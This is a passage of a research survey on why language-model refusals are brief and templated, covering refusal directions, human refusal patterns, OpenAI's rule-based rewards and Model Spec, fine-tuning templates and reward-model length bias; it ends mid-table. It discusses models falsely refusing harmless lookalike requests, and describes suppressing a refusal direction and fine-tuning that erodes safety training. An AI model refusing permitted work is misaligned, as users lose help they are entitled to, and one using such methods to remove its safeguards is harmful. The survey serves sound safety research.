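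Either way, the direction is evidence that a model can refuse, not that it refuses in particular words. Arditi and colleagues suppressed it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then asked the model to repeat one of its own stock refusals. It did, so the suppression had not simply blocked those words. All 13 models they studied had such a direction, but they began their refusals differently. For example, Qwen models typically used "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", while Gemma and Llama models used "I cannot".

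*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several directions related to refusal and compares them to a single control knob, because strengthening any of them makes refusals more frequent. It treats the wording of refusals as a separate question, but the two are not fully separate. In LLaMA 1, the base model's own direction often produced incompetent refusals, so a direction can influence what kind of refusal appears. None of these experiments shows that the direction sets a refusal's length or selects a stock phrase. Qi, Panda and colleagues also found that a base model can finish a refusal it would rarely start, when given the opening words.

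### How people say no

If models learn to refuse from human text, the way people refuse should hint at what the models learn. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, call a refusal a "dispreferred" response. In work going back to Anita Pomerantz's 1984 study of agreement and disagreement, they found that such responses tend to come after a delay and with an explanation, whereas acceptances are quick and short. AI models show the reverse pattern, with short refusals and long harmful answers.

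*Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) measured this asymmetry in video recordings of home and village life in eight languages. On 1,100 occasions when someone needed immediate help, such as getting a knife passed to them, people complied about seven times as often as they declined. In most of the languages they usually complied without speaking, while 73 of 75 refusals included words.

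Of the 90 refusals the researchers classified by design, 57 gave only a reason and 10 combined a reason with "no" or an equivalent. Only six were a bare "no". The other 17 took forms such as questioning the request or turning away. *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer to say yes* describes one motive for avoiding a bare "no", which is that a refusal can imply something negative about the person asking or the request.

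About three quarters of these human refusals gave a reason, but 92% of GPT-4o's refusals in Li, Wang and colleagues' test did not. Models are therefore unlikely to have learned the bare apology and statement of inability from everyday conversation. They could have learned brevity from it, though, because a human reason can be as short as "I'm busy". LLaMA 1's claims of incompetence are closer to the human pattern than GPT-4o's stock sentence, because not knowing how to do something is also a reason.

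The comparison has limits even for refusals. Rossi and colleagues studied small favours among people who knew one another, and someone who refuses to help a stranger commit fraud may feel no need to be tactful. Pretraining text is also mostly written, and people may decline differently in writing than in speech.

For compliance, the comparison with human conversation fails. A person asked for a knife can say "sure" or just hand it over, because the help is a physical act. When a model complies with a request for instructions or an essay, the text is the help, so short human acceptances give no reason to expect a model's compliance to be short. Written answers on internet forums would be a closer match, because a helpful reply there also has to contain the requested content.

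## Written rules that ask for brief refusals

Pretraining could make a model's refusals short, but it probably did not teach GPT-4o its stock apology. A more direct explanation is that developers asked for short, formulaic refusals. Some have put this request in writing, and OpenAI researchers have tested what happens when a model trains on it.

### A target for each kind of request

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from two written policies. The content policy, a simplified example and not one of OpenAI's real policies, sorts requests into categories under erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns each category one of three responses. A request for malware gets a hard refusal, and a person who wants to self-harm gets a soft refusal. The model should comply with requests that only touch on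 these subjects, such as a request to summarise a historical event.

The ideal hard refusal contains a brief apology and a statement of inability, "without excess verbosity". The researchers broke this target into true-or-false statements so that they could check replies against it. One statement, "Additional Content", is true if the reply goes beyond a brief refusal, for example by declining and then offering other information, and it must be false for an ideal hard refusal. A hard refusal also loses marks if it refers to a policy, law or ethical code, or if it encourages the user to seek professional help. The target therefore rules out padding, as well as most explanations for the refusal and most suggested alternatives.

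Soft refusals need more than one short sentence because they must acknowledge the person's feelings and gently encourage them to get help.

When the model should comply, the target is a complete and accurate answer, and the rules don't penalise extra content. They therefore favour short refusals and set no limit on the length of answers. But they don't favour long harmful answers, because a reply with disallowed content ranks lowest whatever its length.

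### Turning the rules into a reward

During reinforcement learning, a second language model, the grader, checks each reply against the statements. It answers "yes" or "no" to each one, and the researchers use the probabilities of those two words to estimate how likely the statement is to be true. They multiply each estimate by a weight and add the results to the score from the ordinary reward model:

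$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the request, $c$ is the reply, $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the ordinary score and $w_i$ is the weight on $\phi_i$. Most of the $\phi_i$ are the grader's estimates for single statements. A few combine several statements, such as the estimated probability that the reply meets the whole target.

An invented example shows how one weight can reverse a preference. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives 2.0 to a one-sentence refusal and 2.5 to a refusal that runs to a paragraph. The grader is certain that the long refusal has extra content ($\phi = 1$) and that the short one does not ($\phi = 0$). With a weight of −1 on extra content, the totals are:

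- short refusal: $2.0 + (-1)(0) = 2.0$
- long refusal: $2.5 + (-1)(1) = 1.5$

The long refusal was ahead by 0.5, and now the short one is. Reinforcement learning will therefore make short refusals more probable.

The researchers did not choose the weights by hand in their main experiments. For each request, they generated four replies of known quality. If the request called for a hard refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one harmful answer. They then adjusted the weights to minimise a penalty for each pair of replies:

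$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero only when the better reply leads by at least 1. In the invented example, the penalty is $1 + 1.5 - 2.0 = 0.5$, so fitting would strengthen the weight further. With a weight of −1.5, the short refusal would lead by 1 and the penalty would be zero.

The ordinary reward model in these experiments was trained on helpfulness comparisons that included no unsafe requests. Its scores did not separate ideal refusals from flawed refusals or harmful answers. When the researchers added the rule-based scores, the combined reward ranked the three correctly, so the preference for brief refusals came from the rules.

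### Effects on refusals

Mu and colleagues report their main result as an F1 score that combines safety and usefulness. The score is $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the share of replies without disallowed content and $b$ is the share of acceptable requests that the model did not refuse. It is high only if both shares are high. In a human evaluation, the model with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, and a model trained on human safety ratings scored 91.7. The second model never produced disallowed content, but it refused about 15% of acceptable requests. The length of refusals does not affect the score.

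The researchers also measured how often replies met every condition of the hard-refusal target, including the one on extra content, when a request called for a hard refusal. This result is less prominent but more relevant to form. The table gives this share for several medium-sized models.

| Training | Replies that met the hard-refusal target |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 0% |
| Outdated safety data | 0% |
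| Outdated safety data, plus rule-based reward | 75% |
| Rule-based reward and example refusals | 77% |
| Human ratings based on the same policies | 94% |

The two models trained on outdated safety data provide the best test of the rules. The first had learned to refuse, and even refused too many acceptable requests, but none of its refusals met the target. For the second, the researchers added the rule-based reward and left the rest of the training data unchanged, and 75% of its refusals met the target. Both models had safety training, so the difference came from adding the reward to that training.

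This is only indirect evidence about length, because the researchers did not report word counts and a refusal can also miss the target by being judgemental or citing a policy. The evaluation used different requests from training, but it relied on the same kinds of judgement as the training reward. On replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader's judgements about extra content were correct 89% of the time.

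Sample replies from the larger models suggest that length did change. When asked how to make a bomb, the model trained only on helpfulness data refused in 55 words, explaining its role and offering to help with something else. The model with rule-based rewards refused in 9 words, and the model trained on human ratings used 8. The rule-based model's reply to a person asking about suicide was longer, at about 60 words, as expected from the soft-refusal target. These are only a few selected examples, but they fit the rules closely.

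In this example, safety training made refusals shorter, but Vicuna's refusals were longer than those of its base model, LLaMA 1. The two cases are compatible if the effect of tuning on length depends on what developers ask for or reward.

The human ratings in the last row of the table also reflected a written rule. The guidelines told raters to score replies from 1 to 7, giving a perfect hard refusal a 7 and marking down refusals that were too verbose. The 94% therefore doesn't show that people would prefer short refusals without those instructions. Conveying the style also took a fair number of ratings, since the share fell to about 1% when the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 replies.

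Writing a rule down had little effect unless training rewarded it strongly enough. In one variant, the researchers set the reward weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal reply to −1 for one with disallowed content, and only 3% of replies met the hard-refusal target. With weights ten times larger, 68% did. In another variant, they fine-tuned a model on ideal refusals, then ran reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model, which did not include the rules. The share of replies that met the target fell from 56% before reinforcement learning to 0% after it.

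The quality of the grader may matter too. Across four sizes of grader, refusal style was good with the smallest, worse with the middle two and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that small graders mainly encourage refusal, so the model learns to refuse well, while mid-sized graders teach it to refuse less often but cannot yet judge style. Their accuracy figures suggest, more specifically, that the mid-sized graders could have rewarded the long refusals the rule was meant to prevent, because they usually misjudged whether a refusal contained extra content. The smallest and largest graders judged this correctly about 90% of the time, but the two middle sizes were right only 8% and 10% of the time.

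### Why developers want brief refusals

Mu and colleagues were particularly concerned about judgemental refusals. Raters without precise instructions may rely on their own preferences, which can make the model overcautious or lead it to criticise users. In one of their experiments, raters favoured replies to requests about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people in other countries. A one-sentence refusal leaves little room for a lecture or for advice that doesn't fit the user.

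A refusal can explain itself without being judgemental, so the rule against extra content is a further choice about style. The grader checks for judgemental language and extra content separately, and a courteous explanation would pass the check for judgemental language but fail the one for extra content.

Developers may also ask for brief refusals because they are easier to check. The researchers say their method suits behaviour that developers can break down into clear statements, and would be harder to apply to something like the quality of an essay. A grader can readily tell whether a reply contains an apology and a statement of inability, but it is harder to judge whether an explanation is tactful and useful to a particular person. A developer who relies on automatic grading therefore has some incentive to ask for the simpler refusal. However, the researchers also used soft refusals,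 so automatic grading does not rule out longer ones.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

Mu and colleagues wrote their rules for an experiment. OpenAI's public rules are in the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Successive versions have increasingly allowed replies other than a bare refusal.

Even the May 2024 version allowed models to decline in ways other than apologizing and saying they can't help. It included a sample reply to an off-topic question, and the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that this reply avoids saying the model won't help. Because the question was merely outside the assistant's assigned job, the example does not show how OpenAI wanted models to refuse harmful requests.

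The February 2025 version put more emphasis on when to refuse. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that a model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but encouraged thoughtful answers on politically or culturally sensitive subjects. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in *OpenAI* (2025), reproduced one of the spec's examples, in which "Sorry, I can't assist with that" is the wrong reply to a question about SAT scores by ethnicity and parental education. OpenAI objects there to refusing a harmless question at all, so the example doesn't imply that the same sentence would be a poor reply to a harmful one.

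The clearest change in form came on September 12, 2025, when OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Spec to safe-completion, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company expected the change to make replies near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. It did not abolish refusals, as the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* still refers to categories of request that "require refusal or safe completion".

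Other revisions called for longer replies in some situations. In October 2025, OpenAI added examples for users with signs of delusions or mania, in which the model acknowledges their feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. In December it added principles for teenagers, under which the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities, and should offer safer alternatives and encourage contact with trusted adults when there is a credible risk. These replies are closer to soft refusals than to the hard refusals used as the target in the 2024 experiment.

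The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI reorganised it around five values and removed most of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the change because the form of a reply should adapt to each user's preferences, including linguistic and cultural ones. Giving everyone the same stock refusal fits poorly with that aim.

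The revision may have little practical effect. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. A model can also keep a habit after its developer deletes the rule that encouraged it, until further training changes the habit.

Another reason to be cautious about using the Spec to explain behaviour is that OpenAI describes it as a statement of intended behaviour that its released models do not yet fully reflect. In March 2026, two OpenAI staff members, Guo and Wolfe (2026), published tests to measure how well models follow the Spec, which would be unnecessary if writing a rule were enough to make a model obey it.

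### How much written rules explain

The 2024 experiment shows that rules can make hard refusals much more common when training enforces them, but not that rules produced the refusals of any particular product. GPT-4o's stock sentence matches the hard-refusal target, but a model could produce the same sentence by copying example refusals or repeating a pattern from pretraining. To find out whether rules caused GPT-4o's refusals, researchers would need its training rules and a version of the model trained without them.

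Dates provide weak evidence. In Li, Wang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 refused without giving a reason far less often than GPT-4o, which fits OpenAI's move to safe-completion. But OpenAI had already begun to release GPT-5, trained with that method, when it changed the refusal style in the Spec. The published change therefore can't have caused the difference in GPT-5's refusals, though OpenAI may have had an internal rule earlier.

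Written rules don't always favour short refusals. Maini and colleagues' instructions for refusals in pretraining data, for example, required an explanation. Other rules leave the form of a refusal largely open. Mu and colleagues contrast their detailed rules with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares replies using general guidelines, such as choosing the less harmful one. Such a guideline doesn't specify how long a refusal should be.

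Anthropic's more recent document, the Claude Constitution, also relies less on specific rules. thezvi describes it as emphasising character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action. This difference may be part of the reason Claude Opus 4.6 usually explained its refusals while GPT-4o usually did not. But GPT-4o is much older, and the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the documents.

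Written rules also cannot explain brief refusals in models that never trained on those rules, such as LLaMA 1. They could still preserve or strengthen an existing tendency toward brevity.

OpenAI's stated aim is now to shorten long answers. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 to produce fewer overly long replies, and in October it made some versions of GPT-6 more concise. These updates concern replies in general, and neither announcement mentions harmful requests.

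In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of replies. Its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not say whether replies had become longer or shorter, or whether the change in length caused the flags. Still, the episode suggests that developers can't assume they can change the length of replies without affecting safety.

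Formulaic wording is partly a side effect of the hard-refusal target. An ideal hard refusal doesn't have to mention what the user asked for, so one sentence can meet all the conditions for malware, bombs and everything else. Varied wording also earns no extra reward, so once a model finds a sentence that scores well, reinforcement learning puts little pressure on it to use another.

The sample replies in Mu and colleagues' study fit this account. The model trained with rule-based rewards and the model trained on human ratings each had one sentence that it used word for word to refuse both the bomb request and a request for malicious code. One model's sentence began with "My apologies" and the other's with "Sorry". Both models were trained under the same policies, so the policies can explain the apology and the statement of inability, but not the difference in wording.

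## Refusal templates in the fine-tuning examples

In Mu and colleagues' experiment, two models trained under the same written policies used different stock sentences, so the exact wording probably didn't come from the policies. Supervised fine-tuning is an obvious candidate, because it trains a model to reproduce complete refusals word by word.

### How one sentence comes to fit every request

Suppose developers pair 1,000 different harmful requests with the same refusal, $y^*$. The training loss over those examples is

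$$-\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\sum_{t}\log \pi(y^*_t \mid x_i, y^*_{<t})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$th request. The loss falls to zero when the model gives probability 1 to every token of $y^*$ after each of the requests. To get there, the model only has to recognise that a request belongs to the harmful group. Whether the request concerns malware or a forged document does not help to predict the reply, so training gives the model no reason to use that information. If each request had its own refusal, the model would need the details of the request to lower the loss.

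Real datasets contain more than one refusal wording. Suppose 70% of the example refusals begin with "I'm sorry" and 30% with "I cannot", regardless of the request. The model does best by learning those proportions. But if the software that runs the model always picks the most probable token, a common setting, every refusal will begin with "I'm sorry". A model's refusals can therefore be more uniform than the examples it learned from.

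### What the example refusals look like

Companies rarely publish their fine-tuning data, so most evidence about the refusals in it comes from public datasets. *Cannot or Should Not?* drew its 8,650 labelled examples from six of these datasets. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and another 884 from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Chatbots therefore wrote at least two thirds of these refusals.

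Many of the refusals gave no explicit reason, and the data contained several clusters of very similar examples. Four annotators independently labelled the reasons for about 500 of the refusals, and all four chose the same category for only 27% of them. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to refusals that gave no clear reason. The sample was chosen for variety, though, so a typical refusal may be easier to classify.

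The datasets also mix refusals of things a model should not do with refusals of things it cannot do, such as producing an image or fixing a program that the user forgot to include. Both kinds can begin with "I cannot", so a model may learn the same opening from harmful and harmless requests.

These data may make refusals look more uniform than they are. The researchers started from known refusals and repeatedly searched for similar examples, which favours typical refusals over unusual ones.

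Templates can also pass from one model to another. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, built an early public safety dataset by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo reply to 2,000 questions written to provoke harmful answers. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo uses 48 words to decline a request about breaking into a house. It apologises, mentions being an AI language model, recommends following ethical and legal guidelines, and offers help with something legal. Any model trained on the dataset learns to refuse the way GPT-3.5-turbo does.

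Bianchi and colleagues also point out that models trained on ShareGPT, such as Vicuna, inherit some of ChatGPT's safety behaviour. This could be why Vicuna's refusals were longer than its base model's, and why so many opened the same way. Copying can explain how a template spreads, but not where the first model got it.

### Learning a fixed refusal

If a model learns a stock refusal without using the details of the request, it should learn an irrelevant stock sentence just as easily. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests. They paired all the harmful requests with one stock refusal, with one fluent but unrelated sentence, or with safe replies specific to each request. They measured how closely the model's replies matched the examples using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order.

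The model reproduced both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even for harmful requests outside the training data. Whether the sentence made sense as a reply evidently made little difference. Scores for the request-specific replies stayed much lower, but that is less informative because a good safe reply can share few words with the example.

The researchers also measured how much training on each kind of reply would change the model's weights. They used the gradient of the loss, which indicates the direction and size of that change. They computed it for the model's final layer, which turns activations into token probabilities, using the same four harmful requests for each kind of reply and without training the model between measurements.

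| Reply paired with the harmful requests | Loss | Gradient size | Similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed string | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Request-specific reply | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

If the loss is the usual average per token, the model gave each token of the fixed refusal a typical probability of about 0.1% ($e^{-6.74}$), compared with about 29% ($e^{-1.23}$) for the request-specific replies. The fixed refusal was nearly as unexpected as the unrelated string.

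Zhang and colleagues accept that base models refuse, and argue only that they are unlikely to do so with a stock refusal. This is consistent with the finding that Llama-3-8B refuses about half of harmful requests before any tuning, because a model can refuse often and still give a very low probability to one particular sentence.

The fixed explanation gave the same reasons for every request. Its gradient was more than three times as large as that of the request-specific replies, so lengthening a template did not make it equivalent to a tailored reply. Length could still explain some of the differences, because the gradients from different tokens partly cancel when averaged over a long reply. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of a reply's length, its connection to the request and how familiar it was to the model.

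The training examples also seem to affect how varied the model's openings are. Only 0.2% of the request-specific replies used for training began with a conventional refusal prefix. Models trained on them opened their replies to harmful requests in more varied ways than the chat versions released by Alibaba and Meta. The released versions had received much more training of other kinds, so the examples may not account for all of the difference.

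### How long the template lasts

Zhang and colleagues suspected that a model would easily lose a habit it had learned so easily. They fine-tuned three base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, then on 10,000 more ordinary examples with no safety content. The safety replies were either stock refusals, drawn at random from a fixed set, or specific to each request. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, before and after the second round of fine-tuning.

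| Base model | Stock refusals: before | Stock refusals: after | Request-specific: before | Request-specific: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 75% | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 87% | 11% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Models trained on request-specific replies were safer at both points, but their safety did not always decline less. The Llama model's rate of harmful replies rose by 38 percentage points with stock refusals and by 26 with request-specific replies, which fits the prediction. The increases were close for Mistral (63 and 60 points). For Qwen, the increase was larger with request-specific replies (30 points, compared with 26), so the model trained on them was safer after the second round only because it had started out safer.

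The difference was clearer when the second round consisted of 7,473 maths problems. The Llama model trained on stock refusals fell from a 61% refusal rate to 16%, while the model trained on request-specific replies fell from 68% to 34%.

Familiarity may be part of the reason. In a separate experiment with preference training, the researchers chose among replies that had all passed a safety filter. When they preferred the replies the model found most predictable, 15% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful at first and 59% after further training. When they preferred the least predictable replies, the rate rose from 13% to 66%. The two sets of preferred replies may still have differed in length and in how closely they addressed the request.

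### Removing the refusal statement

Kim and Kim edited the example refusals, so their experiments come closer to isolating the template's effect. They took 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and used a language model to make three versions of each reply. One version kept only the refusal statement, another only the rationale, and the third both, with the statement first. The rationale-only reply to a request about counterfeiting states that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties, but includes no refusal statement.

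The researchers fine-tuned four base models on each version, along with the same 1,024 ordinary examples. They then tested the models on the harmless requests in XSTest that resemble harmful ones. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Base model | Statement only | Rationale only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 75% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 68% | 44% |
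| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 65% | 37% |

All four models gave the fewest false refusals when trained on rationales alone, and this reduced safety only slightly. The three Llama models complied with only 2% to 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and no model in the table complied with more than 5%. On a second set of harmful requests, the rationale-only Llama model complied with 6%, compared with 2% for the other two, but the gap mostly disappeared when GPT-5.1 judged the replies instead. A model can therefore learn to withhold harmful help without learning a refusal statement.

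The statement also did less damage when it came later in the reply. The Llama model complied with 39% of the harmless requests when the statement was at the beginning, 58% when it was in the middle, and 60% when it was at the end. The other three models improved too.

Rationales worked best when they named what the user had asked for. Llama models trained on such rationales complied with 80% of the harmless requests, compared with 66% for those trained on rationales that used general phrases such as "this kind of behavior".

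### Separating the template from its length

Statements are much shorter than rationales, so brevity might have caused the false refusals. To check, Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence. These replies averaged 98 characters, close to the 89 of the refusal statements. The Llama model trained on them complied with 74% of the harmless requests, compared with 48% for the statement-only model. The other three base models showed the same pattern. The longest replies, which combined a statement and a rationale, produced some of the highest rates of false refusal. Length alone therefore can't explain the difference.

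Refusal wording was not essential either. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the Llama model's compliance with harmless requests dropped from 71% to 44%, almost as low as with a refusal statement. This was probably because the phrase appeared only in safety examples, always followed by a warning, so a model that had written the phrase tended to continue with a warning. When asked about fixing a cracked pipe, one such model thanked the user, described pipe work as potentially dangerous and recommended a plumber.

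Varied wording helped somewhat. When the researchers replaced the original statements with 15 differently worded ones, the Llama model's compliance with harmless requests rose from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% with no statement. Mistral and Qwen also improved, but Gemma did not. However, Mistral's compliance with harmful AdvBench requests also rose, from 1% to 10%.

The most direct evidence about formulaic wording comes from the first token of each reply. Kim and Kim measured its entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one token:

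$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, and $e^H$ is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. On harmful requests, the Llama model trained on both parts had an average entropy of 0.04, or about 1.04 options, while the rationale-only model had 1.11, or about 3. On ordinary requests, the two models differed much less (0.62 and 0.76). Both models had safety training, so the near-certain opening came from the refusal statement in the examples.

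Some of these effects appear even without fine-tuning. An untuned Llama model with a few example conversations in its prompt complied with 81% of the harmless requests when the safety examples contained only rationales, and with 52% when they also contained refusal statements.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers an account of why a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When a model trains on a request $x$ with reply $y$, the probability of $y$ after another request $x'$ also changes:

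$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

$K$ measures how similarly the model processes the two requests, meaning how much an update made for one affects the other. If "How to kill a python process" is similar enough to a request about killing a person, training the model to refuse the second will also make it more likely to refuse the first. In the paper's measurements, harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes stayed highly similar throughout fine-tuning, so ordinary training did not separate them.

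This account suggests why a refusal template could make the problem worse. A thousand examples with the same refusal all raise the probability of the same text, so their effects add up when the model gets a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one. Varied refusals would spread the effect over many texts.

Kim and Kim found a similar pattern when they added safety examples. As the number of examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the statement-only Llama model's compliance with harmless requests fell from 48% to 16%. The rationale-only model's compliance hardly changed, going from 71% to 70%.

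They also tested whether a refusal statement becomes attached to particular words. They chose five words, such as "steal" and "shoot", and trained a separate model for each. Each model saw a refusal statement only when the harmful request contained its word, as about 51 of the 256 safety examples did. Of the five Llama models, the one trained to associate a given word with refusal statements always complied least often with harmless requests containing that word. For example, compliance with harmless "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72% in the "shoot" model but stayed at 88% or higher in the other four.

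The result for "money" was less specific. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% in the model trained on that word, but also to 42% in each of the other four models. Each word had only 50 test requests, so some of the smaller differences amount to a few replies.

Much more than alarming words can trigger a refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part from harmful training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from a cabinet legally and securely. A Llama model whose refusals had been removed declined 4% of these harmless versions. After the model was fine-tuned only on harmful requests and refusals, it declined all of them. Even when ordinary examples carried four fifths of the weight in training, it declined 71%.

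In another test by Xue and colleagues, a Llama model refused 96% of ordinary maths questions after training on harmful requests paired with refusals, plus about 22,000 general examples. A similar Qwen model refused 30%. When the researchers replaced the general examples with 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, refusals of maths questions dropped to 1% or less. The Llama model also became somewhat less safe, as the success rate of harmful requests on one test rose from 1% to 8%. The researchers did not vary the wording of the refusals, so these results show how far refusals can spread but not whether a template is responsible.

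Bianchi and colleagues added as many as 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and found no loss of general ability. But the model trained on the most safety examples gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

### Conflicting results on false refusals

Zhang and colleagues did not find that stock refusals cause more false refusals. On the harmless XSTest requests, their Llama model refused 9.2% after training on stock refusals and 9.6% after training on request-specific replies. Almost none of those request-specific replies began with a refusal prefix, so one would expect clearly fewer false refusals based on Kim and Kim's results.

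The mix of training examples may be one reason. Safety examples made up 20% of the training data in Kim and Kim's experiment and 10% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which also used about nine times as many ordinary examples. A model that learns from more ordinary requests may be less likely to apply the template too widely.

The studies also counted refusals differently. Kim and Kim's judge counted any reply with an apology, disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if the model went on to help. For example, when asked about shooting a goal in football, one model apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave useful tips. The judge counted this as a refusal. A model that learned to start with an apology will do badly on this measure. Zhang and colleagues' judge instead checked whether the reply tried to provide what the user wanted.

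The strict rule could therefore have exaggerated the effect of refusal statements. It probably did not cause all of it, because the "Thank you for asking!" models also did badly, and that phrase contains no apology or warning. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the increase in false refusals is weaker evidence about templates than the near-certainty of the first token.

### Why copying does not always make refusals short

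Copying explains the formulaic wording well, but it does not by itself predict one-sentence refusals, because many example refusals are longer. Kim and Kim found that 1,922 of the 2,163 replies in the dataset from Bianchi and colleagues, or 89%, contained both a refusal and a rationale. After these replies were edited to a standard format, they averaged 457 characters, or roughly 75 words. A model that copies them should refuse at some length, as the Llama model did when asked about blowing up a house.

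Refusal length varies with the fine-tuning examples. Zhang and colleagues measured refusals from three Llama models. The one trained on stock refusals wrote the shortest, averaging 17 words, and the one trained on request-specific replies wrote the longest, averaging 71. All three had safety training, so the difference in length came from the example replies.

Short examples could therefore produce short refusals in a commercial model, but companies have not released the data that would show whether they did. Public chat logs contain many one-sentence refusals as well as longer ones. A developer with a written rule calling for hard refusals could also have written or selected short examples on purpose, in which case the rule would have caused the short refusals through the examples.

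The length of harmful answers probably does not come from the safety examples, which are meant to exclude such answers. It more likely comes from the model's ordinary training examples of how to write instructions or essays. None of these experiments compared the lengths of harmful answers after training on different refusals.

Later training can also undo what a model learned from the examples. This happened when Mu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ideal hard refusals and then ran reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model.

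## What reward models pay for in refusals and in answers

In Mu and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary reward model overrode the form of the example refusals. Many reward models also score longer replies higher, which is a common explanation for long answers. But a reward that lengthens answers should lengthen refusals too, unless something counteracts it.

### How length bias lengthens ordinary answers

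Length bias begins with whoever compares the replies, and part of it is a reasonable preference for detail. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer the same requests under different instructions, then compare each reply with its normal one. Detailed replies did better than normal ones, and concise replies did worse. But a normal reply pasted three times lost to the original more often than it won, and replies full of broad, unrelated details also lost to the normal reply more often than they won. The researchers conclude that length raises scores mainly by adding information.

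Human experts also tend to choose longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), at least 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of answers to clinical questions, and the answers they preferred were longer. In the 5,168 comparisons analyzed for predictors of choice, length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinician's choice slightly better than the clinicians' own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did.

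A correlation between length and score doesn't always mean that the grader is biased toward length, though. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges graded answers against a list of criteria, and all six tended to give longer answers to the same question higher scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet two groups of answer sheets had almost equal mean scores (0.875 and 0.868), even though answers averaged about 230 characters in the first group and 520 in the second. The paper's explanation is that, within a question, the answer that covers more of the criteria is usually both longer and better.

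A reward model has no such list unless its developers provide one. It learns from pairs in which a judge preferred reply $y^+$ to reply $y^-$, and training lowers

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for a reply to request $x$, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Nothing in the formula records why the judge preferred $y^+$. If preferred replies are often longer, the reward model can lower its loss by scoring length itself.

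In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Across 4,000 replies, the model tended to give longer ones higher scores. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a sentence that uses the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine". The fine-tuned assistant answered in 23 words. After reinforcement learning with the biased reward model, it used 35 words and merely added the proverb at the end.

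The same year, Singhal and colleagues studied length correlations in *A Long Way to Go*. According to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), one remedy from the Singhal paper is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of length.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues measured how much reward models rely on length. The preferred reply was the longer one in 58% of their test pairs, which also came from Anthropic's data. The table shows how often reward models built from two language models picked the preferred reply, before and after the researchers corrected for length.

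| Reward model | Correct when the preferred reply was longer | Correct when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|
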